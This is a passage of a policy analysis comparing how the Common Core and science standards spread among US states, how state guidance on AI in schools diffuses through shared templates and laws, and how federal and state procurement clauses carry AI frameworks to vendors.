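In December 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which prohibits methods that had helped spread the Common Core. *Myth vs. Fact*, a document from Senator Murkowski's office, sets out the main clauses. No federal officer may "condition or incentivize" a grant, a contract, a preference in awarding either, or a waiver on a state's adoption of particular standards. The ban names the Common Core and extends to any other standards "common to a significant number of States", a phrase the Education Department had used in its waiver rules. States do not have to submit their standards to Washington for approval.

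Under two further clauses, now in the U.S. Code, nothing in the act stops a state from withdrawing from the Common Core, and no federal officer may take any action against a state that does.

Most states kept the standards after the ban, which suggests that federal pressure was not all that had held them in place. In September 2017 Danilova reported that most of the original adopters were still using the standards in some form, and the Center for the Study of Federalism says analysts had found few major departures in the revised versions by then. By 2015 schools had already changed their lessons and trained their teachers, and switching again would have cost money. The waiver rules had probably mattered more while states were still deciding whether to go through with the change.

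### How the science standards spread

The Next Generation Science Standards define what pupils should learn in science from kindergarten to the end of high school. *States Soon to Weigh Science-Standards Adoption* (Robelen, 2013) reported that the 26 states that helped develop the standards had promised only to "give serious consideration" to adopting them. The final text came out in April 2013, and the federal government offered states no reward for adopting it.

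States adopted the science standards slowly. By January 2014 only eight and the District of Columbia had adopted them, Education Week (2014) reported, and by the spring of 2015 the number had reached 13. Science was also more divisive than mathematics or English, and disputes over evolution and climate change delayed adoption in West Virginia and Wyoming. West Virginia then adopted a version it had altered to reflect doubt about climate change, according to Education Week (2015). Some districts in states that had not adopted the standards, such as Florida and Pennsylvania, used them anyway.

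*An Event History Analysis of the Policy Adoption* (*Educational Policy*, 2025) contrasts the science standards with the Common Core, which many states adopted at first but which later became controversial. Twenty states and the District of Columbia adopted the science standards in full, another 24 states based their own standards on them, and none withdrew.

| | Common Core | Next Generation Science Standards |
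|---|---|---|
| Final text | June 2010 | April 2013 |
| Early adoption | 39 states in about two months | 8 states and D.C. in about nine months |
| Most states with full adoption | 45 and D.C. | 20 and D.C. |
| States with their own version of the text | 21 (2017) | 24 |
| States that withdrew | 3 to 8, depending on the count (2017) | 0 |

The Common Core and the science standards fared more similarly than their reputations suggest. In 2017, 38 of the Common Core's 46 adopters still used it in its original or an edited form. Of those, 17 had changed nothing, compared with 20 states that adopted the science text in full. The science standards may have lost more of their content, because a state that writes its own version from the start can leave out anything. The largest difference is when states made their edits. Nearly every state adopted the Common Core whole and many edited it later under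 political pressure, while more than half of the states that used the science standards edited them at the outset.

### What explains the difference

The best-supported cause of the Common Core's troubles is the shared tests. Between 2011 and 2016, more than half of the states that had planned to use the tests dropped them, while at most eight of the 46 adopters dropped the standards themselves. The same governors, legislatures and voters were judging both, so general hostility to the Common Core cannot explain the difference. Science has faced far less testing. Federal law requires reading and mathematics tests every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, but only three science tests in a pupil's whole schooling. The comparison between the tests and the standards is imperfect, because Washington paid for the tests directly. That made them the most visibly federal part of the project,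 so some of the anger at them was probably about federal involvement.

Federal money is another plausible cause, but it does not explain which states repealed the standards. Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina all applied for Race to the Top grants and won none, so receiving the money did not turn them against the Common Core. They may have repealed the standards because they had no grant to lose, or the winning states may have supported the standards more strongly from the start.

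The money may have done more harm by bringing in states that had doubts. In 2010 these states had a strong reason to adopt the whole Common Core within 61 days. States with doubts about the science standards could wait or adopt an altered version, as West Virginia did. If so, much of the opposition to the science standards came before adoption, when a state could settle it by editing the text, while much of the opposition to the Common Core came afterwards, when the obvious remedy was repeal.

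States were free to adapt the science standards, and no federal grant depended on adopting them. The record cannot show which of these mattered more, because neither the science standards nor the Common Core had one without the other. Race to the Top rewarded states only for adopting standards nearly identical to those of other states. The science standards had no such rule because no grant was tied to them. *For states, by states*, a study of 18 state education agencies, describes an approach that left each state to decide whether and how to take part.

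States' freedom to adapt the science standards also affects the count of withdrawals, because a state that has written its own standards has nothing to withdraw from. If West Virginia cut more of the material on climate change, researchers would record a revision, but news reports might well call the same cut a repeal in a state that had adopted the full text.

Timing could have helped the science standards, which came out as the fight over the Common Core was growing and officials were busy with new lessons and tests. A Florida physics professor told Education Week that the Common Core was "sucking up all of the educational oxygen", and opponents may have been just as preoccupied. Officials had also seen the problems a rushed adoption could cause. Some states adopted the science standards years after publication, so they had less time to change their minds. Indiana took more than three years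 to repeal the Common Core. But by 2017 the earliest science adopters had kept their standards for longer than that and none had withdrawn, so late adoption cannot be the whole explanation.

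## How is guidance on AI in schools spreading among US states?

State guidance on AI in schools is advice, usually from a state's education agency, on how pupils and teachers may use tools such as ChatGPT. It typically covers cheating, pupils' privacy and how to choose software. AI guidance reached 26 states in about 16 months, while the science standards took about two years to reach 13. States have moved this quickly without a single national text to adopt, as they had with the Common Core, or a federal contest like Race to the Top to reward them for acting.

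### From almost none to 40 states

Education Week (2023) reported that in the autumn of 2023 only 2% of state education technology officials said their state had any effort under way to provide AI guidance. California had published the first version of its guidance that September. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, part of a toolkit for education officials, lists 26 states with guidance by January 2025. Later counts come from The 74's *More Than Half the States Have Issued AI Guidance for Schools*, *States Take Next Steps on Governing AI Use in Schools* by the National Association of State Boards of Education (NASBE), and two editions of a directory that Playlab, an organisation that runs AI projects with schools, maintains. The earlier edition is *AI State Policies*.

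| Date | States with guidance | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 26 | TeachAI |
| Mid-2025 | At least 28 | The 74 |
| End of 2025 | 34 | NASBE |
| June 2026 | 37 | Playlab |
| September 2026 | 40 | Playlab |

The trackers use different rules, so small differences between the counts in the table mean little. Playlab counts states loosely, including New Jersey, which offers a glossary and a list of resources, and Tennessee, where the state itself has issued no guidance.

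Most state guidance on AI in schools is non-binding. The California Department of Education says its guidance is "in no way required to be followed". *States and AI* (2026), from the Center on Reinventing Public Education, looked at 20 states that had moved early on AI and found that 16 had issued guidance, all of it non-binding. *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), a tally current to November 16, 2026, counted only states that had enacted a comprehensive policy and found at least 11.

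### Ohio, step by step

Ohio went from optional advice to a legal deadline in under two and a half years. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools* describes most of this history.

1. In February 2024 Innovate Ohio, a state initiative, and the nonprofit AI Education Project launched a toolkit to help districts write their own policies. It summarised 21 existing sets of AI guidelines, and districts could ignore it.
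2. Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, convened a coalition of educators, businesses, nonprofits and state officials. In November 2024 it recommended that districts set a policy on AI and listed what the policy should cover, including privacy, ethics and contracts with vendors.
3. In 2025 the legislature put the idea into the state budget, House Bill 96. The bill told the department to write a model policy by December 31, 2025, and told every district, community school (Ohio's name for a charter school) and STEM school to adopt a policy by July 1, 2026.
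4. The department dated its model policy 2025 and released it in early January 2026, according to Playlab. Districts had about six months left.

The law is looser than many accounts of it. NASBE writes that districts must adopt the state model or a local policy "aligned with it", and *Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026) gives the same account. But the statute only requires "a policy on the use of artificial intelligence" and adds that a district may adopt the department's model. It does not mention alignment, and neither of its two clauses sets a penalty. A district could comply with a one-page policy that shares nothing with the state's. Few superintendents will read the statute, though, and one who relies on the summaries will think the model is binding, so the misreading makes it a de facto requirement in that district.

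Adopting the model is also the easiest way to meet the deadline. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) is a ready-made policy with blanks for the district's name. It bars unapproved tools and assignments that require a tool the district can't provide. It leaves other decisions to districts. For example, they should have procedures for investigating suspected misuse, but must work these out themselves. Government Technology's *Ohio's School AI Policy Expected to Evolve With Technology* describes a model with few specifics and quotes a department official who fully expected to revise it.

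### Newer laws tie districts to the state's text

NASBE calls Ohio the first state to require district policies, but Tennessee did so a year earlier. The table draws mainly on an April 2026 survey of state laws by the Education Commission of the States, which advises state policymakers.

| State and year of law | What districts must adopt | Link to a state text |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, 2024 | A policy on AI in teaching and assignments, which they report to the state | None |
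| Arkansas, 2025 | A policy that defines authorised uses and leaves final decisions to a human employee | None |
| Ohio, 2025 | A policy on AI use | Optional model |
| Idaho, 2026 | A policy on generative AI | Must align with the state framework |
| Virginia, 2026 | Policies on AI in teaching | Must be consistent with state guidance |
| Utah, 2026 | A policy on AI use, with a review at least every two years | Must follow from the state model, which is also the default |

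The laws of 2024 and 2025 require districts to have a policy, while those of 2026 also require the policy to follow what the state has written. Playlab reports that Florida's State Board of Education adopted a similar rule in September 2026 and gave districts until July 1, 2027 to bring their policies into line. Most states have no such laws. Only seven of the 28 states and territories in the survey by Harrison and colleagues had issued or planned to issue regulations or mandates for districts, and the survey probably overstates activity because the agencies that answered were already working on AI. Many officials told the researchers they had no authority to order districts to do anything.

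The Education Commission of the States (2025) told Pennsylvania legislators that Tennessee's law bypasses state policy in favour of local control. A private body, the Tennessee School Boards Association, filled the gap with a model policy in June 2024. Playlab says, without giving figures, that most districts adopt it word for word. If so, district policies may be more uniform in Tennessee than in Ohio, even though no official wrote the shared text.

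Idaho's Senate Bill 1227 requires each district's policy to "align with the statewide generative artificial intelligence in education framework". The State Board of Education approved the framework in August 2026, but the legislature still has to consider it. If lawmakers accept it, it will take effect before the 2027–28 school year, according to Idaho Education News' *State board roundup* (2026).

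Virginia's House Bill 1186 and Senate Bill 394, which took effect on July 1, 2026, require the state's education department to write guidance on AI in schools. School boards must adopt policies consistent with that guidance, which the department had not yet developed at that point. *Virginia To Establish Guidance for Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026), a summary by the law firm Williams Mullen, also describes a $2 million pilot program to help districts try out AI tools.

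**Utah.** The state's first framework, in 2024, was "not mandatory", the public radio station KUER reported at the time. Utah Code's *Model artificial intelligence use policy* (2026) now requires every district to have a policy and applies the state's model policy to any district that fails to adopt one. The statute lists 15 requirements for the model policy. For instance, it must ban teachers from letting generative AI grade work on its own and require schools to tell parents in writing when they use generative AI in class. These requirements are largely new, and the 2024 framework did not become law. Under the statute, a framework is an optional document that a district may write to inform its policy.

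Other states have required officials to write guidance that schools do not have to follow. Illinois lawmakers ordered their state board to produce guidance by July 2026, and the board wrote a 409-page document that is purely advisory.

### How the wording travels

Code.org, Digital Promise and several other education organisations published the TeachAI toolkit in 2023. Its sample guidance is a complete draft that a school system can download and edit, though TeachAI warns that it is "not a definitive model".

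The Utah State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Utah P-12 Education* (2024) has the same seven guiding principles as the sample guidance in TeachAI's toolkit, in the same order and almost word for word. It credits the toolkit on its last page. It also keeps a footnote from the toolkit that cites the September 25, 2023 version of ChatGPT as a source for the definition of generative AI. The footnote remains in the board's *AI Framework* (2026).

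Utah's drafters did make changes. One item, on documenting AI use, opens with a stray drafting instruction, "Please include the following narrative." A more important difference concerns surveillance. TeachAI's sample rules out using AI to monitor classrooms in order to hold teachers accountable. Utah's text says only that AI use must follow privacy laws, and it adds that AI could scan pupils' written messages for signs of distress. TeachAI may have added its ban after Utah's drafters retrieved the toolkit in January 2024.

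Ohio's model policy never mentions TeachAI. Its three footnotes cite a federal law, a state rule and a sample policy from the Ohio School Boards Association. Some of its sentences are still close to TeachAI's:

| Topic | TeachAI's sample | Utah, 2024 | Ohio, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible use | "will vary depending on the context" | Same | Same |
| What users may use AI for | "solely for educational purposes" | Same | "solely for educational and related operational purposes" |
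| Values to uphold | "respect, inclusivity, and academic integrity" | Same | "respect and academic integrity" |

The wording could have reached Ohio through another document, such as the school boards' sample. Either way, counting the states that cite TeachAI would understate its influence.

Federal guidance has spread the same way. TeachAI's sample borrows the phrase "humans in the loop" from a 2023 report by the US Department of Education, and Utah's framework repeats both the phrase and the citation. The cover page of the department's later toolkit for school leaders, *Empowering Education Leaders* (2024), describes it as "non-regulatory". Utah, Alabama, Wyoming, Colorado and Louisiana had already issued guidance by the time the toolkit came out in October 2024.

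Other intermediaries have written part or all of some states' guidance. North Carolina and North Dakota based their roadmaps for schools on the work of AI for Education, a group that trains teachers, according to its directory *State AI Guidance for K12 Schools*. Harrison and colleagues found that outside organisations led the drafting in Colorado and Arizona, while the state education departments advised and endorsed the result. Few state agencies have any staff dedicated to AI, so a good template saves them a lot of work.

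The same people also contribute to guidance in more than one place, which DiMaggio and Powell would call normative pressure. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) acknowledges a panel that included staff of Khan Academy and Common Sense Media, and James Larimore, chair of the EdSAFE AI Alliance. The TeachAI toolkit that Utah cited lists a "Larimore, J." among its authors, very probably the same person.

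There is less convincing evidence that guidance spread through the Southern Regional Education Board, which serves 16 states. In 2025 its AI commission published nine recommendations, which included writing guidance for different groups of users and setting procurement policies. But ten of the 16 states were already on TeachAI's list in January 2025. By September 2026, 13 of the 16 (81%) had guidance, compared with 27 of the other 34 states (79%). The board may have influenced what its members wrote, or helped officials meet one another earlier, but it doesn't seem to have made states more likely to issue guidance.

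Within states, officials share examples directly with districts. Matthew Winters of the Utah State Board of Education told EdTech Magazine (2025) that he collected frameworks from districts across the state and gave them to districts that had not yet written one, telling them, "Here's what all of your colleagues are doing."

### Copying or learning?

Shared wording shows where a text came from, but not why a state wanted it. An agency with one overworked official might read several templates and choose TeachAI's as the best, which is sensible and involves more judgment than mimicry does. But the agency could not check whether the guidance worked. Published results from state trials of AI tutoring software concern the tools, not the guidance. Nobody has yet shown that pupils or teachers do better in states with guidance than in states without it.

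Some officials cite what other states have done as a reason to act. The Texas AI in Education Task Force (2026) writes that Texas has "lagged behind the majority of states" in issuing guidance. Alaska's governor made much the same argument about teacher evaluation in 2012. The Texas report also gives other reasons, such as the number of teenagers who talk to AI companions.

The order in which states adopted guidance is weak evidence for or against their influencing one another. Playlab listed ten states without guidance in September 2026: Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, South Dakota and Texas. Nebraska borders three of the others, and we would expect such a cluster if states watch their neighbours. But neighbouring farm states also tend to have small education agencies and strong traditions of local control, and either could explain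 the cluster without any influence between states. Many of Playlab's entries give only a year of release, which is too coarse for the event history methods that researchers used to study lotteries and smoking bans.

TeachAI's *Guidance for AI in Education* reviewed the guidance that US states had issued by January 2025, identified six common themes and turned them into checklists for the next drafters. Some of those states had started from TeachAI's own sample, so their agreement on the themes partly reflects TeachAI's views. This makes the number of adopters harder to interpret, and a state that follows the checklists because so many others agree may give those views too much weight.

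Similar wording may also become weaker evidence that one agency drew on another's guidance, because two agencies that use the same chatbot could produce similar sentences without reading each other's work. Playlab reports that Illinois used AI, mainly ChatGPT, to help research and edit its drafts.

Adams, Rodgers and colleagues (2026) tested the theory more formally in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Concerns*. They compared federal documents with those of California, Texas, Florida and New York, using material from January 2023 to January 2026, and interpreted the results through policy diffusion and DiMaggio and Powell's theory. They found that the states converged with federal guidance in some respects and diverged in others, depending on political support, institutional capacity and policy priorities. They describe federal guidance as a "normative reference point", meaning that states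 measured themselves against it without having to follow it, which fits Utah's borrowed phrase. But the four states are an odd sample for studying how guidance spreads, because according to Playlab's dates only California had issued any guidance by January 2026.

### Is there a federal money incentive?

Federal policy since 2025 has encouraged schools to use AI. An executive order of April 2025 set up a White House task force on AI education and aimed to prioritise training teachers in AI. In July 2025 the Education Department proposed favouring AI projects in its competitive grants. This gives districts seeking these grants a reason to plan AI projects, but neither measure directly rewards states for publishing guidance or names a text they should adopt. Race to the Top, by contrast, directly rewarded states for adopting common standards.

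The timing also suggests that federal money has mattered little. Twenty-six states had guidance before the order. About a third of the other 24 issued it during 2025, and about three in eight of the remaining 16 did so in the first nine months of 2026. Those rates are rough because they combine different trackers, but neither resembles the rush of August 2010. A December 2025 order instead asks federal agencies to consider withholding grants from states with AI laws the White House dislikes.

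State and private funding has also gone mostly toward using AI. New Jersey gave 12 school districts $1.5 million for AI projects, and Microsoft offered Washington State's schools free use of its Copilot assistant for three years.

### Frameworks without instructions

Boser and Hensley (2026), in *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance*, reviewed the guidance of 34 states and Puerto Rico for the Learning Agency, an education consultancy. They judged that it offered many frameworks and glossaries but few policies a school could use. They report that states tell districts to choose AI tools carefully without saying which ones help pupils learn. States also expect districts to use AI well but seldom pay for training, and most name no team that schools could contact. On privacy, states mostly tell schools to obey existing laws. Boser and Hensley also found that no state's guidance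 had become a clear model for others, which casts doubt on the idea that states are learning from the best.

The critics did praise one passage on cheating, Utah's, as "clear and straightforward". Most of that passage is TeachAI's sample text. The main addition is a phrase about requiring "personal context, original arguments, or original data collection", which also appears in Delaware's guidance. Either Delaware took the phrase from Utah or both took it from an earlier edition of TeachAI's toolkit. This suggests that borrowed text can be good, and that the critics might have preferred state guidance that copied more of the sample text.

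Officials have kept guidance vague partly because it can quickly go out of date. One told Harrison and colleagues that "in six months, everything that I'm saying now could be obsolete", and that the agency had kept its guidance at a very high level to avoid overreaching. General principles also suit states where districts expect to decide for themselves. But districts then have to turn the principles into rules, which is a burden, especially for small ones.

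The newer laws address part of the criticism. Boser and Hensley wanted states to make districts define and ban cheating with AI. Utah's statute comes close, since its model policy must bar pupils from using generative AI for academic work unless a teacher allows it for a specific purpose. *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026), a May review by the advocacy group ExcelinEd, found that districts were still mostly responsible for vetting AI tools. It also found that most of the bills states were considering did not require vendors to show that their products had passed tests for accuracy or bias before pupils used them.

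## Do government contracts carry AI frameworks from one agency to the next?

A procurement clause is a term in a government purchasing contract that the seller must meet. It can make a voluntary framework compulsory for a supplier without any new law, because a company that refuses the term may lose the sale. Most state guidance on AI in schools, by contrast, places no requirements on the companies that sell the tools. Procurement clauses matter for AI because most American cities buy their AI systems rather than build them, as Royall (2025) writes in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* after seven years of evaluating technology for San Antonio.

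### From a White House memo to a subcontractor

The "Unbiased AI Principles" of the Trump administration show how a policy text gets into a contract.

1. The president set the policy. An executive order of July 23, 2025 told agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.
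2. The White House budget office, OMB, turned the policy into instructions. In OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of December 11, it ordered agencies to put terms on the principles into every new solicitation for an LLM. A solicitation is the document that invites companies to bid. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their own purchasing rules.
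3. Each department passed the instructions to its own buyers. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in a letter on contracting dated May.
4. Contracting officers put the terms into solicitations and contracts. They must ask every LLM vendor for at least four things: its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of the system, help for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask how the company trained the model and how it tested for bias.
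5. The company that wins the contract passes terms on to its subcontractors, which lawyers call flow-down.

No law makes developers follow the principles, and those that sell nothing to the government can ignore them, but federal suppliers will find them hard to refuse. OMB tells agencies to label the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor won't correct a violation. The label may also matter under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that lie to get federal money, because the act covers only false statements that are material.

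The contractual link is weakest when an agency buys through a reseller. OMB concedes that what the agency can learn then depends on whether the developer, which has no contract with the government, is willing to cooperate.

The principles are a presidential policy, but a voluntary framework would reach subcontractors in the same five steps if OMB told agencies to require it. OMB could do that with the NIST AI RMF at any time.

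### The cybersecurity precedent

Government contracts have already carried a voluntary NIST text from one agency to another. NIST Special Publication 800-171, published in June 2015, lists security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information, such as engineering drawings for a weapon. It does not bind any company by itself. The version that defence contractors now follow has 110 requirements, including a second proof of identity at login for many users.

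The Defense Department made the list compulsory in August 2015, when it rewrote a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, to require contractors that handle such information to meet the NIST requirements. Companies protested that they could not do so at once, and in December the department gave them until December 31, 2017. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the same clause in any subcontract that involves the protected information. A small machine shop that makes one bracket for an aircraft company may therefore have to meet the NIST requirements even if it has never dealt with the Pentagon.

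The department had also tied its contracts to whichever version of the publication was current when it issued a solicitation. NIST could therefore change the terms of future defence contracts by revising its own guidance. In May 2024, days before NIST published a third revision, the department issued an order that kept contractors on the second.

For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. In July 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors had not consistently put the required safeguards in place, including strong passwords and multifactor authentication. From November 30, 2020, companies had to score their own compliance and file the result before they could win new work. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, so scores can fall as low as −203.

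CyberSheath, a security company that sells compliance services, commissioned a survey of 300 defence contractors in 2022. Only 13% reported a score of 70 or more, although the deadline for meeting all 110 requirements had passed nearly five years earlier. CyberSheath benefits from evidence of poor compliance, but the contractors supplied the scores themselves.

Self-reporting was plainly too weak, and the department had already begun work on a replacement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It published the first version in January 2020 and simplified it to three levels in 2021:

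| CMMC level | What the contractor must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | The 110 requirements of NIST 800-171 | Usually an accredited outside assessor, every three years; the contractor itself for some contracts |
| 3 | The 110, plus 24 from a stricter NIST publication | Government assessors, every three years |

The rules that created the program took effect in December 2024, and the matching contract clause took effect on November 10, 2025. The department planned to phase in the requirement over three years, with outside certificates becoming a normal condition for winning Level 2 contracts on November 10, 2026.

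NIST's list became a contract term within about two months of publication, but compliance spread much more slowly, and more than ten years passed before the department began to require outside proof of it.

The Defense Department precedent supports the expectation that the NIST AI RMF will spread in the same way, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, a buyer can check whether a company requires a second proof of identity. The outcomes in the AI RMF, such as understanding the context in which a system will operate, are vaguer, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a company had achieved them. Second, the Defense Department is a single, very large customer, and many of its suppliers have no other buyer for their missile parts, whereas AI companies have plenty of other customers.

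### How one state's terms reach the others

State and local governments have less buying power and often pool it. In cooperative purchasing, one government invites bids and negotiates a contract that others can then use without holding their own competition. The biggest channel for states is ValuePoint, which the National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO) runs. It works roughly like this:

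1. A lead state, often Utah for technology, publishes a solicitation, compares the bids and negotiates a master agreement with one or more vendors.
2. Another state that wants the same product signs on to the agreement. It can add terms of its own, but it starts from the lead state's text.
3. Agencies in that state, and often its cities and school districts, place orders under the agreement.

If the lead state's lawyers leave out any right to test a product for bias, thirty other states that sign on will lack that right too, except those that notice the gap and negotiate an addition. A good clause would spread just as easily. Most of the officials involved would not have chosen it, so this process is even more passive than the copying that political scientists call imitation.

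Cities may gain bargaining power by joining. Royall's team in San Antonio ran nearly 30 pilot projects, then put responsible-AI requirements into the city's larger purchases. It soon found that one city lacked the market leverage to make vendors accept them. A vendor that can afford to lose San Antonio's business may be more reluctant to lose that of forty cities using the same contract.

### What the contracts contain

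Some of the best evidence on what these contracts contain comes from *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo by Kim and Kesari (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. In ongoing research, they sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida by subject.

| Type of provision | Share of provisions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
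| Standard boilerplate, such as indemnities | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity, such as encryption and breach notices | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 90 |

The approximate numbers are calculated from the percentages. Only about 90 provisions covered fairness and accountability, so even if each was in a different contract, at least 120 of the 215 contracts had none.

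Kim and Kesari also used a separate dataset that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, compiled in 2023. It covers 621 AI contracts across all 50 states. More than four in five of the contracts went through NASPO ValuePoint.

This is good evidence that contract wording can spread. If about 500 contracts come through one platform, the lead state's lawyers set the starting terms for a large part of the market. But that count measures use of the platform, not how similar the texts are. ValuePoint offers many master agreements with different vendors, and a state can add its own terms. The 77% figure doesn't prove that states copied one another either, since lawyers everywhere use similar language on indemnities. Comparing the contracts' wording, the method that reveals TeachAI's sentences in Utah's school guidance, would show how much the states share.

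The same evidence suggests that AI frameworks are not yet spreading with the contracts. The contracts hardly mention the subjects that the NIST AI RMF covers, such as testing, bias and accountability. Kim and Kesari's first recommendation is that states adopt standard clauses aligned with the NIST framework, which suggests that the contracts don't already have them. Dhiman's observation that procurement increasingly treats the framework as a baseline may be true of the questions officials ask, but there is little sign of it yet in the contracts vendors sign.

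The study could understate the framework's reach in two ways. First, many contracts in the national dataset probably predate the framework, since NIST published it in January 2023 and the average contract runs for seven years. (The dates of the 215 contracts may differ.) Second, counting provisions gives every sentence equal weight. The Defense Department brought 110 security requirements into its contracts with a single clause, and a line requiring compliance with the NIST AI RMF would likewise count as only one provision. Such a line would probably fall under transparency or accountability, though, and those categories are small.

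Long contracts also make the gaps last. In 2013 Michigan signed a contract worth about $50 million for MiDAS, a system to help detect fraud in unemployment claims. Over the next two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and 93% of its fraud findings were false. In 2022 the state signed a ten-year contract with Deloitte, worth about $78 million, to replace it. Even after these errors, the new contract, like the old one, had no meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits, according to Kim and Kesari. They suggest that agencies respond to failure by choosing an established vendor and a longer contract, which feels safer but postpones the next chance to negotiate.

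### What federal buyers demand in late 2026

OMB's earlier memo on buying AI, M-25-22, covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, according to the National Law Review. The December memo on the Unbiased AI Principles adds to it. The December memo lasts for two years unless OMB extends it, and it does not apply to national security systems. It asks agencies to amend existing LLM contracts where practicable, before extending them.

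The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole federal government, has gone further with a standard clause on AI. Federal agencies can order from the pre-negotiated contracts in its Multiple Award Schedule, so a term that GSA puts there reaches many agencies at once. The Schedule is the federal equivalent of a lead state's master agreement.

GSA published a first draft on March 6, 2026 and a second on June 17, and it released the final text at the end of September. Vendors objected strongly to the drafts, and the terms changed a great deal:

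| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contractor supplies or uses AI in the work | An LLM processes government data | Government buys a product with an LLM as a material feature |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both | Must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers further down | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four types of supplier | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
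| Cost of removing the system if GSA ends the contract for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the order |

The table draws on the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the comparison in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), and the report *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

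The final clause still places substantial duties on vendors. They must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that they must report a material violation within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas GSA's June proposal allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

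GSA made the clause effective on October 19, 2026 and planned to add it to its schedule contracts on November 6. It used a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking, a step still to come. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. When GSA changes the schedule contracts, it sends their holders a modification to accept. Bradley (2026), writing about an earlier planned version, said that holders would have 60 days to accept or risk losing their contracts. If GSA kept to the November 6 date and the same period applies, the deadline would fall in early January 2027.

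The clause's formal status therefore matters less to a schedule holder than the date on the modification. No company has to hold a GSA contract, but one that earns a large part of its revenue that way can't easily refuse the modification.

The NIST AI RMF has played a small part in the development of GSA's AI clause. GSA mentioned it once in the nine-page March draft, in a list of documents that vendors would have to provide on request. The arguments over later versions were about government data, foreign components and political bias. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, found that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the objectors. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA adopted a similar rule for subcontractors. GSA also defined one category of protected information much as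 Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed at a public session in July.

Federal contracts do carry policy quickly from one agency to the next, and they have carried the text the White House chose most forcefully. NIST's framework was older, longer and more widely cited, but no one with authority over contracts made it a condition of sale.

### California and the GovAI Coalition

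California also tries to influence the market through its purchasing. Under a 2023 order, the state wrote guidelines for buying generative AI. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30, gave two state agencies until July 28 to recommend new certifications for companies that want state business. Those companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties.

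The order by itself requires nothing of vendors. The law firm Akin writes in its summary, *Executive Order N-5-26*, that the agencies must develop certification criteria, but Newsom asked them only for recommendations that "may be incorporated" into contracting. Akin also notes that the order does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts. As with Ohio's school policy law, readers of a summary might prepare for a stricter rule than the one the governor signed.

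In September 2026, Newsom went further by signing a law on certifying independent organisations that review AI systems for safety risks (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Their reviews could one day back up what vendors attest. *California's AI Transparency Stack* (Hake, 2026) describes a larger bet that the rest of the market will reuse the evidence California obtains as a buyer. That is plausible, since a company that has written a careful account of its bias testing for California has little reason to write a different one for Oregon. But it remains a forecast until the state makes the certifications a condition of contracts.

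San José launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to help local governments share AI policies and purchasing tools. Kim and Kesari report that it has grown to more than 3,000 members across 900 government agencies. In April 2026 the city council approved moving the coalition to an independent nonprofit. Vendors cannot sit on the coalition's procurement committee, whereas in the GSA process their comments visibly changed the text.

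San José's best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a form on which a vendor describes its training and test data, how well the system performs and how the company updates it. The city asks for one only when a purchase looks risky, and its privacy office approves low-risk requests without further review. For a high-risk system, the office carries out an impact assessment, collects the form, and sends the material to cybersecurity and privacy staff before testing begins. The Colorado Office of Information Technology has a comparable process for every proposed use of generative AI in state government, and bases its risk assessment on NIST's framework. Colorado is one of the clearer cases of the NIST framework entering government purchasing, though officials there use it as a checklist rather than as a commitment from vendors.

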